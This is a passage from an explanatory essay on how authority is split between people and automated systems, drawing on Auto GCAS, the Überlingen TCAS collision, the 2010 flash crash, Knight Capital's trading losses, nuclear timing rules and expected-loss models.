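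But a lever can't warn the operator that the position signal is weak. Supporters of teammate designs want machines to report problems, object and sometimes act first. Shneiderman could fairly reply that a warning light would do the first of these without being presented as a colleague. The more serious disagreement is about authority. Some experts Mavridou and colleagues interviewed said a robot may need to guide or temporarily override a person when there is an error or too little time. A designer who sees the machine purely as a tool is unlikely to give it that power, although Shneiderman accepts full automation for devices such as airbags, where nobody has time to take part.

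Other critics think the metaphor hides unequal responsibility. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, argue that collaboration implies partners of similar standing, each capable of taking moral responsibility. An AI product can't take moral responsibility, and in a workplace the employer usually owns it. A worker who thinks of it as a colleague may misjudge who is answerable for its actions and whose interests it serves.

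When a machine has the authority to act but a person is responsible for the result, the person has to check the machine's work as well as do their own. Neogi and colleagues call this an authority-responsibility mismatch. They describe a Penn State simulation of a delivery service in which five electric vehicles made 60 flights in a day. One vehicle had a failing battery and would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers tried different ways of distributing information and timing the checks, but none detected the fault perfectly, and checking increased everyone's workload.

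When the partners became busy, they postponed checks until it was too late for the checks to be useful. Unlike a late delivery, a skipped check usually goes unnoticed, because most of the time nothing is wrong. Airlines counter this by explicitly requiring pilots to monitor each other, and Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of teams may need a similar rule. Without one, a peer who is responsible for the machine's work could end up as its supervisor but be too busy to check it.

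### What happens when the person says nothing

*Plan or not* (2014) compared supervised and peer-to-peer teaming directly. Nineteen students each worked with a simulated robot in an office building after a disaster. They could see only what the robot's camera showed, and had 20 minutes to report casualties from as many of the 16 rooms as possible while also solving visual puzzles. One minute into the search, the students learned which doors were blocked, but the robot did not have this information.

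After each action, the robot beeped and gave the student ten seconds to choose the next one. If the student didn't respond, the supervised robot kept waiting, while the peer robot carried out the next step in its own plan. With the peer robot, the ten seconds therefore gave the student a chance to veto that step.

Students with the peer robot reported more rooms and could spend more time on the puzzles. Even with a person's help, the supervised robot did no better than the planning robot working alone. The researchers estimated from the attention each robot needed that one person could manage 2.3 peer robots or 1.7 supervised ones. Students let the peer robot choose more of its own actions as the search went on, then intervened more often again near the end.

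Much of the advantage probably came from the peer being a more capable robot. *Plan or not* acknowledges that the peer also had a higher level of automation. Unlike the peer, the supervised robot could not take a goal such as "search these four rooms" and work out the moves, though machines under supervisory control normally can.

The students' ratings of their own workload hardly differed. The paper also reports no significant difference in situation awareness (p = 0.67), but its test statistic, F(1,17) = 3.50, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. The study is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that working with a peer leaves awareness unchanged.

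Missing the ten-second window rarely mattered, because at worst the robot pushed against a blocked door and lost some time. The researchers also left robots with faulty knowledge of their task for later work. So the experiment shows that a capable robot gets more done if it doesn't wait for instructions, but leaves open whether a robot acting as a peer would be safer when its next step could hurt someone.

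Researchers need to give both designs the same machine to separate the effect of the role from that of the robot's abilities. An experiment with simulated unmanned vehicles defending a base came closer to this. The same people worked both as operators who directed the task and as members of a team with fixed roles. Some had a human partner, while others had an automated one. The researchers varied the mission's complexity, but a test for fast failures would also have to vary how long people had to intervene.

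### Speaking up before anyone asks

Another experiment looked at what successful teams say to each other when technology fails. Twenty-two pairs of participants served as navigator and photographer for a simulated drone. They believed an AI was flying it, but the pilot was an experimenter following a script. The team members communicated by text and flew ten 40-minute missions.

The researchers introduced two kinds of failure. In the first, a display went blank and a team member had to get the missing information from somebody else. In the second, the supposed AI misunderstood its partners or flew on before the photographer had taken the picture, and somebody had to call it back. The researchers counted messages that offered information unprompted and messages that requested it.

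| Teams | Unprompted messages per minute, no failure | During display failures | During failures of the "AI" pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-performing | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Middle | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Weakest | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

The best teams volunteered the most information when the pilot itself failed, although the total number of messages did not differ significantly between the groups. These teams also asked more questions during these failures than when everything worked, which the researchers had not expected. When a partner behaves strangely, its teammates may have to find out what it has misunderstood before they can give it the right information.

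These figures don't prove that volunteering information caused the better results. The researchers grouped the teams partly by how many failures they had overcome, and had designed those failures so that teams could solve them only by communicating. Good teams may also have had more attention to spare for writing messages.

Participants had limited time for each target, but more than a few seconds. Even the best teams sent only about 3.7 messages a minute, including questions, during the pilot's failures, or one every 16 seconds. A six-second failure would usually be over before the next message. For failures that short, volunteered information helps only if it comes beforehand, like the remark about the mast.

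An assistant that watches for problems can at least make sure somebody notices them. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to manage four simulated drones mapping a wildfire (*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*). In one scenario, a drone's battery drained unusually fast. In another, worsening visibility affected all four drones. Each pilot went through both scenarios with and without an assistant, which displayed a risk score, sent messages when the risk changed and recommended a response. The pilot made the final decision.

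| Scenario | Pilots who acted with the assistant | Average response time | Pilots who acted without it | Average response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draining battery | 10 of 10 | 43 s | 2 of 10 | 78 s |
| Poor visibility | 10 of 10 | 34 s | 5 of 10 | 67 s |

Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant difference in performance, or in workload, situation awareness or trust measured after each trial. However, the assistant seems to have affected whether pilots acted. In the battery scenario, eight pilots acted only with the assistant and none acted only without it. If the assistant had no effect, the probability of such a one-sided result would be less than 1%. In the visibility scenario, where the split was five to none, the probability would be about 6%.

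The averages understate the difference because they leave out the pilots who never responded. But the experiment was exploratory, and the assistant's alerts were scripted to match the problem. Nine of the ten pilots followed its recommendations both times, though the experiment didn't test what they would have done with a wrong one.

The pilots in this study also had time to intervene. Even with the assistant's help, they took more than half a minute on average to respond, which is fast enough for a draining battery but far too slow for a drone about to hit a tree. The assistant helped them notice the problem sooner, but they still had to choose a response and carry it out.

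### When two are worse than one

Adding a partner can also make a decision worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved making a decision.

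This doesn't rule out teammate designs. In most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, so both worked on the same question. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate subtasks in advance. The average effect in those three was slightly positive, but there was too little evidence to distinguish it from no effect.

The tasks were mostly ones such as classifying images or making forecasts, not stopping a failure within seconds. Still, the results suggest caution about having partners consult each other in an emergency. Consulting takes time, and it may make the outcome worse if the person overrules a more accurate machine. If the designer knows which partner is better at a particular decision, it may be best to assign it to that partner beforehand. For example, the winch operator is better placed to judge the distance to the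 mast, while the software is better at keeping the helicopter level as it moves.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Airline pilots divide the work, check each other's actions and learn to speak up, habits known as crew resource management. Manufacturers and airlines have explored whether automation could take over some of the second pilot's work. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the aircraft during cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, the flight would have only one pilot.

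The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the findings of a research project on these ideas in 2025. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot during cruise would be as safe as flying with two. The concerns included a pilot falling ill or becoming drowsy while alone, the loss of cross-checking, trips to the toilet, and sleep inertia, which is grogginess after waking up.

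Cruise normally allows more time to deal with a problem than any other part of a flight, which makes it seem the most suitable part to fly with one pilot while the other rests. However, a resting pilot who needs several minutes to wake up, reach the seat and understand what has been happening can serve as a backup only for failures that develop slowly.

The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows how difficult it is to join an emergency halfway through. Tsamados and colleagues cite it as an example of people losing awareness of an automated system. The captain was on a rest break and two copilots were at the controls when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The captain returned about a minute and a half later, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after that. None of the three recognised in time that it had stalled, so having more pilots in the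 cockpit doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

An automated copilot would not get sleepy, but Neogi and colleagues doubt it could replace everything a human crew contributes. They cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of the incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases there was no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. A machine that only follows procedures could have done little in those cases. The analysis covers only successful interventions, so it can't show how often pilots made things worse, but it does indicate how much they have to improvise.

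Many designs for electric air taxis rely on computers to control several rotors continuously. If the control system fails completely, it is unclear whether one pilot, or even two, could recover the aircraft. Neogi and colleagues argue that safety analysts should not count on a pilot to deal with a fault if the pilot would lack the time, awareness or skill to respond.

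## Automatic protection that acts before a person can

Even when nobody could respond to a fault in time, people can decide beforehand what a machine must not do and what will stop it. On the port crane, for example, engineers could set the cable sensor to apply the brakes when the load is about to hit something.

### A limit, a monitor and a simple action

Automatic protection starts with a limit, such as one metre between the load and the nearest truck. A monitor predicts whether the machine is about to cross that limit. The monitor may be a mechanical switch, a program or, for AI agents, another AI model. If it predicts a crossing, it triggers a fallback action, such as braking, that is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. Once the danger is over, control returns to the machine or a person.

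Engineers can trust the fallback more than the system it guards because the fallback does much less. The crane's main software has to estimate weights and plan movements, while the brakes only have to hold. But the monitor needs independent data. If it took the container's weight from the software that treats a full container as empty, it would miscalculate the swing too. MCAS, the software on the 737 MAX, also acted without waiting for the pilots, and one faulty sensor could trigger it.

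The monitor should trigger the fallback when

time left before the limit ≤ time the action needs + margin

The crane's brakes need one second. With a half-second margin, they come on 1.5 seconds before the load would cross the limit. If the swing becomes visible three seconds before the crossing, the monitor can watch it for 1.5 seconds to see whether it dies down by itself. A longer margin would stop more harmless swings, but without any margin, the load would cross the limit if the prediction were slightly late.

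### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have fainted, lost their sense of direction or concentrated too hard on a target. A warning is no use to a pilot who has fainted. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor et al., 2011) argued that large further reductions in accidents would require a system that flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

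The F-16 now has an automatic ground collision avoidance system, known as Auto GCAS. According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, the software predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares it with a terrain map stored on board. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and puts it into a 5 g climb (five times the acceleration of gravity).

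To decide when the system should act, its developers had pilots fly toward the ground at many dive and bank angles. The pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Auto GCAS waits until the pilot has only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. (That figure presumably runs to the last moment at which a pull-up would still work, since the pull-up itself can take several seconds.)

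Waiting this long keeps the pilot and the computer from interfering with each other. Pilots who are flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up before the system acts, and those who haven't can no longer save the aircraft unaided. An earlier trigger would interrupt many more pilots who knew what they were doing. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the design priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because a pull-up in the middle of a close formation could cause an accident, and pilots may switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

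One rescue became well known because the aircraft's display recorded it. The pilot of an Arizona Air National Guard F-16 fainted during an 8.1 g manoeuvre at just over 17,000 feet, and the aircraft dived more and more steeply for 20 seconds. When the software took over, the aircraft was at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, with its nose almost 55 degrees below the horizon (AviationSafetyX Wiki, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*). It was losing about 275 metres of height every second, and even a steady 5 g pull-out would have used more than another kilometre. The intervention window was long compared with the others in this section, but the unconscious pilot could not use it. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reported that this was the system's fourth confirmed save.

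The total has grown since. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the difference may be one later rescue. The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Unlike the saves, which happened in service, the 98% is a developer's estimate of what the system can do.

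The pilot keeps some control during the rescue. A conscious pilot can pull back on the stick to make the aircraft climb harder than the automatic 5 g, and the first pilot the system saved did so.

Auto GCAS also has false activations. A pilot quoted by SOFREP, a military news site, recalled many early complaints about unwanted pull-ups during strafing, when a pilot dives to fire at a target on the ground. He attributed one to rising ground behind the target. In his experience, the system intervened if a pilot approached too slowly and at too shallow an angle, or much too fast and steeply, but not on a correct approach. He still wished the Air Force had introduced it years earlier, because he thought it would have saved four of his friends.

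### Two orders over Überlingen

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which chooses the avoidance maneuver but leaves the flying to the crew. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first alerts the crew with a traffic advisory. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend", and the system relies on both crews to follow their instructions.

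On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, contains a timeline of the last minute.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
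| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb"; the pilot is already starting to descend | TCAS: "descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | The pilot starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew report their TCAS descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
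| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Either order would probably have prevented the collision if it had been the only one. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed beneath it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing would have passed beneath it. Instead, each crew followed a different plan that required its own aircraft to descend, and the two aircraft met about 1,100 feet below their original altitude.

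The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, noticed the contradiction three seconds after the advisory and pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Nobody on board said that TCAS should have priority. The BFU found that the crew had not taken into account that the other aircraft would very likely receive the opposite advisory. About 35 seconds remained, so the crew could have obeyed TCAS but had very little time to work out why they should.

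The controller could not help them settle it. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years, and was also guiding a delayed Airbus to another airport. He did not know that maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert more than two minutes before the crash and tried to warn Zurich, but could not get through because of problems with the telephone lines. The Zurich controller also missed the Boeing crew's report of their descent, which was his only remaining way to learn of the TCAS advisories because the system did not transmit them to his screen.

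Pilots had received conflicting orders from TCAS and controllers before. Albright (2012) describes two Japan Airlines jets, together carrying 677 people, that came within 35 feet of each other in January 2001 after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. John Law, who managed the European programme for airborne collision avoidance, was preparing a bulletin on poor responses to TCAS advisories when the aircraft collided over Überlingen. In one case in Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin*, a controller gave an avoiding instruction opposite to the advisory.

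Albright points out that under US rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller, while the international rules did not cover such conflicts. The BFU described the international and national rules as incomplete and partly contradictory. Three months after the accident, it asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the international rules, to give TCAS priority whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after the advisory. In 2004 the BFU recommended that pilots respond to an advisory immediately, unless that would endanger the aircraft, and "never manoeuvre in the opposite sense".

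The ban on opposite manoeuvres matters because TCAS has already given the other crew an instruction. A crew who ignore their advisory and stay level give up their half of the separation, but doing the opposite also cancels the other aircraft's half. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's view that the system allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it, even if that means departing from a controller's instructions. According to *Investigation Report May 2004*, checking with the controller first could use up the time needed for the manoeuvre. The investigators also recommended that aircraft transmit their advisories to controllers automatically, so that controllers would know when to stop giving instructions.

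### A five-second halt and 45 minutes without one

Automatic protection can also stop a market. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Much of the selling pressure fell on the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. A fund manager had set a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, and it sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. According to an investigation by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Prices stabilised when trading resumed.

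The mechanism, known as stop logic, pauses trading to guard against a chain reaction. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price falls below a certain point. A fall can trigger these orders, which push the price down further and trigger more of them. During the pause, people and programs can still enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group (2010) argued that this supplied the buyers the market needed.

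A person can do little in five seconds, which is about as long as the crane operator needs to stop one load. Trading programs can do much more in that time, and many of the new orders may have come from them. The pause gave buyers time to arrive before the next trade, whether or not a person made the decision to buy.

CME had an interest in praising its own mechanism, but an SEC and CFTC (2010) staff presentation also placed the start of the rebound at the pause. Still, this was a single event, and nobody can know what prices would have done without the pause. The recovery was also incomplete. FIA, a futures industry trade association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. Pausing the E-Mini also did not stop everything connected to it. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash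 crash, say regulators* describes how the selling program kept running until 2:51 and a second crisis began in individual shares at about the time of the pause.

Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because nothing stopped its malfunctioning software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an update a few days earlier. Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, ran on eight servers. A technician copied the new code to only seven of them. The eighth still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the signal that switched it on. The old function no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept buying or selling.

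On 1 August 2012, the eighth server received 212 customer orders when the market opened. These led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Compared with the F-16 and crane cases, Knight's staff had ample time to respond. In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Senior staff noticed the unusual positions at the opening but did not know where they came from.

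Knight's monitoring tool relied entirely on people. It raised no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers fail in the same way as the eighth.

Knight could have stopped the router without diagnosing the problem. It had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The router built up positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate from zero, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. A working connection might have interrupted trading but prevented ruinous losses.

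Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build such a stop. The router had an automatic limit, but it only kept the price of each order within 9.5% of the best price in the market, so it could not catch millions of unwanted orders at normal prices. It also did not apply to orders that Knight had received before the opening, which included all 212. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

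### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear regulators set a period during which a plant has to protect itself without human action. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) tells inspectors to expect this period to last about 30 minutes after a fault calls for a safety system. If a fault develops faster than that, the safety system should start automatically.

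Suppose a pipe breaks and pumps automatically start to cool the reactor from a tank. An operator has to open a valve to a second tank before the first runs dry, which takes four minutes. Even if the designer expects the operators to understand the fault after 12 minutes, the safety analysis may not assume they start before minute 30, so the first tank has to last at least 34 minutes. If it holds enough water for only 25, the designer should normally make it bigger instead of asking the operators to hurry. The rule requires designers to lengthen W to suit people, and if the operators need 40 minutes to understand the fault, the analysis has to use 40 instead of 30.

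ONR calls the 30 minutes a design principle and did not derive it from measurements of how quickly operators respond. The principle is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet know what is happening. The association of western European nuclear regulators also sets 30 minutes for reactors, but it counts from the start of the fault, while ONR counts from when the operators receive an indication. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

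In *Item B-17*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated the benefit of more automation. It assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail about once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. If these figures were right, automating an urgent action would cut its failures 100-fold, but automating a later one would cut them only tenfold. The NRC warned that the analysis was very uncertain. It eventually closed the question without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

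ONR allows exceptions to the 30 minutes. For example, it accepts that a crane driver may be able to respond much sooner, because the driver is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right response is always to stop. The operator in the port is less well placed to respond quickly, because that crane drives itself.

### Who can override whom

The four protections leave people with different amounts of authority.

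| Protection | Who or what carries it out | What people can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground-collision avoidance (F-16) | The aircraft's computer | Pull up harder |
| TCAS advisory | The crew | Depart from it if following it would be too dangerous |
| Market pause (CME) | The exchange's computers | Enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade |
| Nuclear safety system | Automatic equipment | Start or reinforce it, but not cancel it while the plant still needs it |

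A hard limit holds whatever the person does, while a person can deliberately override a soft one. A hard limit makes sense if crossing it is never right and the fallback does little harm. Knight had no reason to buy more shares than its customers had ordered, so a hard stop on duplicate orders would have done it little harm. Soft limits make sense when people may have information that the monitor lacks, as when an operator swings a load out of the way of somebody on the ground.

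People also override automatic protection when it is right. The Tupolev crew did this at Überlingen, and so did the simulator drivers who resisted swerves that would have saved them. But giving machines too much authority has also caused accidents. On China Airlines flight 140, the autopilot was in a mode for abandoning a landing, and the pilots could not override it with their controls. They tried to land anyway, and the conflicting commands made the aircraft stall and crash. The manufacturer later changed the autopilot so that pilots could always override it.

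An override is useful only if the person has time to judge that the machine is wrong and then act. The time available to correct a false activation may be as short as in a real emergency. If a car brakes hard for a shadow and the driver behind is two seconds away, a cancel button that takes three seconds to find and press is too slow to help. Designers can't rely on the person to correct such short actions, so they have to make false activations rare or mild.

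The rules for nuclear plants and the F-16 compromise by letting people add to the protection but not easily weaken it. A plant operator who sees trouble coming may start the cooling before the automatic system does. ONR also wants operators to be free to act if a safety system fails to work properly, so the restriction applies only while the system is working. This arrangement depends on knowing which action is safe. More cooling is usually safe for an overheating reactor, and a harder climb is safe for an aircraft diving at the ground, as long as the wings and the pilot can withstand it. Neither climbing nor descending is safe in itself for two airliners on a collision course, because one crew can safely climb only if the other descends.

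### When a pause helps and when it is dangerous

An automatic pause can give people more time to respond. If the cable sensor stops the crane's load safely above the quay, the operator can take ten minutes to find the mistake, correct the weight and restart the lift. Supervisors handle this kind of unhurried decision well, and the automatic stop lets the operator make one instead of reacting to an emergency.

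This works only if stopping the machine also stops the harm. Halting Knight's router would have stopped the unwanted orders at once, but the shares it had already bought could still have lost value while staff worked out what to do. The pause also has to be long enough for the decision people need to make. An advisory committee that examined the flash crash thought the five-second pause had worked well that day, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that some members worried it could be too short after major news. Traders can refill an order book in seconds, but they need longer to decide what a bank's collapse means for its share price.

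Longer pauses prevent people who urgently need to sell from doing so. If only one exchange pauses, they may take their orders to other exchanges that have fewer buyers. After the flash crash, the chairman of the SEC said that differences in the exchanges' trading rules had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on limits that would pause trading in an individual share if its price moved too far.

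Some machines can't safely pause. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may avoid one collision and cause another. A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so the protection has to include cooling as well as a shutdown. At Überlingen, if both crews had stayed level until they had sorted out the contradiction, they would probably still have collided. An F-16 can't stop in mid-air, so Auto GCAS leaves it climbing with its wings level, which gives a pilot who has just regained consciousness some time to work out what happened.

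## Models for deciding who should hold authority, and when

The cable sensor on the port crane would sometimes stop a load that was in no danger, and every unnecessary stop costs money. A designer can choose between relying on the sensor and relying on the operator by comparing the average loss under each.

### Comparing expected losses

Let p be the chance that the machine fails dangerously during one operation, and L the loss if nobody and nothing prevents the harm. A supervisor misses the intervention window with probability m, which a designer can work out from the spread of response times. Automatic protection misses a failure with probability q. It also triggers by mistake in a fraction f of the operations that are going well, at a cost of C each time. The expected losses per operation are then

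supervision: p m L

protection: p q L + (1 − p) f C

With p = 0.001, L = $1,000,000, q = 0.05, f = 0.002 and C = $50,000, protection loses about $150 per operation. About $50 of this comes from failures it misses and $100 from false activations. The supervisor's figure depends on the time available. The operator with a median response time of 2.5 seconds misses 67% of two-second windows, which costs $670 per operation, but only 4% of six-second windows, which costs $40. The two designs break even at

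m = q + (1 − p) f C / (p L)

or about 0.15 in this example. That corresponds to a window of 4.2 seconds for this operator, and 5.7 seconds for the more variable operator with the same median.

The break-even point moves a long way if one of the inputs changes.

| Change to the example | Expected loss with protection | Break-even m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $150 | 0.15 |
| A false activation costs $500 | $51 | 0.05 |
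| Protection can't recognise one failure in five | $340 | 0.34 |
| Failures are ten times rarer | $105 | None |

In the last row, the machine fails only once in 10,000 operations. A supervisor who misses every failure then loses $100 per operation on average, less than the $105 lost with the protection. Nearly all of that $105 comes from false activations, which don't become rarer when the machine improves. Engineers who make a machine more reliable may therefore also have to make its protection more selective or reduce the cost of false activations.

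### What the formulas leave out

A company could keep the supervisor and add the protection. If the two missed failures independently, only 0.2% of failures would get past both in a six-second window (0.04 × 0.05). But a single faulty sensor can mislead both the protection and the supervisor reading the display. In the worst case, the protection misses every failure that the supervisor misses, so 4% get past both and the protection only adds false activations.

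The formulas also treat m as fixed. When the protection deals with most failures, the supervisor gets less practice and has less reason to watch, so m may rise from 4% to, say, 20% after the company installs the protection. This does little harm while the protection works. But if it does not react to an unfamiliar type of failure, the supervisor is now five times as likely to miss that failure too.

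Unfamiliar failures also make q hard to estimate. Engineers measure it on the failures they have thought of, and the third row of the table shows what happens if those are only four-fifths of all failures. More testing on the same list would not reveal the error.

Finally, the comparison slightly favors the supervisor. It counts unnecessary interventions against protection but not against the supervisor, although people also stop healthy machines. It also omits the supervisor's responses that are in time but wrong, because m doesn't include them.

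### Warning the driver or braking for them

A machine that detects danger can warn the person instead of acting. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare these options for a driver who has not braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. The computer has to judge both whether the traffic is dangerous and whether the driver is already responding. Let a be the chance that it recognises a real danger, b the chance that it correctly sees that the driver is not braking, and r the chance that the driver responds properly to a warning. Then

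chance that a warning prevents the accident = a b r

chance that automatic braking prevents it = a b

With illustrative values of 0.95 for a, 0.99 for b and 0.6 for r, a warning prevents 56% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. Automatic braking prevents more whenever some drivers fail to respond to the warning.

The computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one equally often whether it warns the driver or brakes automatically, but the consequences differ. A false warning annoys the driver and may teach them to ignore the next one, while braking hard for nothing can cause a rear-end collision. The computer could make fewer such mistakes by waiting to collect more information, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that delaying a warning leaves the driver less time to react. Automatic braking can wait until almost the last useful moment, as the F-16's ground-collision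 avoidance system does, but a warning has to come early, when the evidence is weaker.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machines may sometimes have to take authority without human permission, even in systems designed to keep people in charge. In another of their examples, a driver begins to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The machine would have to block an action instead of supplying one, either by stiffening the steering wheel or by briefly ignoring the driver's steering.

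### An engine failure near the point of no return

During a take-off run, the crew can safely stop only up to a certain speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails, the rule is to stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise to take off on the remaining power and return for an emergency landing.

The rule is simple, but Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that pilots have only one or two seconds to apply it. In that time they have to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of an engine failure, and the alert may be false. The correct response to an engine failure alert also changes at V1, from stopping to continuing the takeoff.

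Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. It allows for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation or can't make up their minds, and for different costs of wrong and late decisions. He then calculated the expected loss, given that an alert has sounded, when the pilot decides and when the computer does. Neither should always decide:

- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
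- Almost at V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

Some invented figures illustrate why the choice of who should hold authority changes as an aircraft speeds up. An airliner that gains four knots a second and has a V1 of 140 knots is ten seconds from V1 at 100 knots, but only one second from it at 136. The real margins are slightly longer, because the aircraft accelerates more slowly after losing an engine. Suppose one alert in five is false. A computer that obeys every alert will stop the aircraft unnecessarily when the alert is false, while a pilot with enough time will recognise the error. Suppose also that stopping too late does 20 units of harm, and that stopping unnecessarily does 1 unit at 100 knots and 5 at 136, since hard braking from a higher speed is more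 dangerous.

| Speed when the alert sounds | Chance that the pilot is too late | Expected loss if the pilot decides | Expected loss if the computer decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 knots | 0.1% | 0.8 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.016 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| 136 knots | 30% | 0.8 × 0.3 × 20 = 4.8 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |

At 100 knots, the pilot's ability to spot a false alert matters more than the computer's speed, but at 136 knots the pilot has no time to use that ability. Always letting the pilot decide therefore works badly in the last seconds before V1, while always letting the computer decide gives up the pilot's judgement during the much longer period when there is time for it.

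A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" would spare the pilot from having to interpret the message. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found in an experiment that such messages were more effective than a conventional display. But Inagaki reports that improving the display while leaving authority with the pilot did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority between pilot and computer did.

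Inagaki calls his result a proof, and it is one within the model's assumptions. To use it on a real aircraft, engineers would need to know how often alerts are false and how often pilots hesitate at each speed, and to decide where the middle zone begins and ends. Aircraft makers already apply a milder form of this idea. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the system may hold back the fire bell until, for example, the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1. The pilots keep their authority, but the designers have removed a decision that pilots would have had little time to make.

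### Letting the machine start the switch

Inagaki's proposal is a form of adaptive automation, in which control moves between the person and the machine as conditions change. Under the principle of human-centred automation, only the person should decide when control moves. But the engineer William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, argued that people need help most when they have little attention to spare for requesting it, and that someone with enough attention to instruct and monitor an assistant could probably do the task alone.

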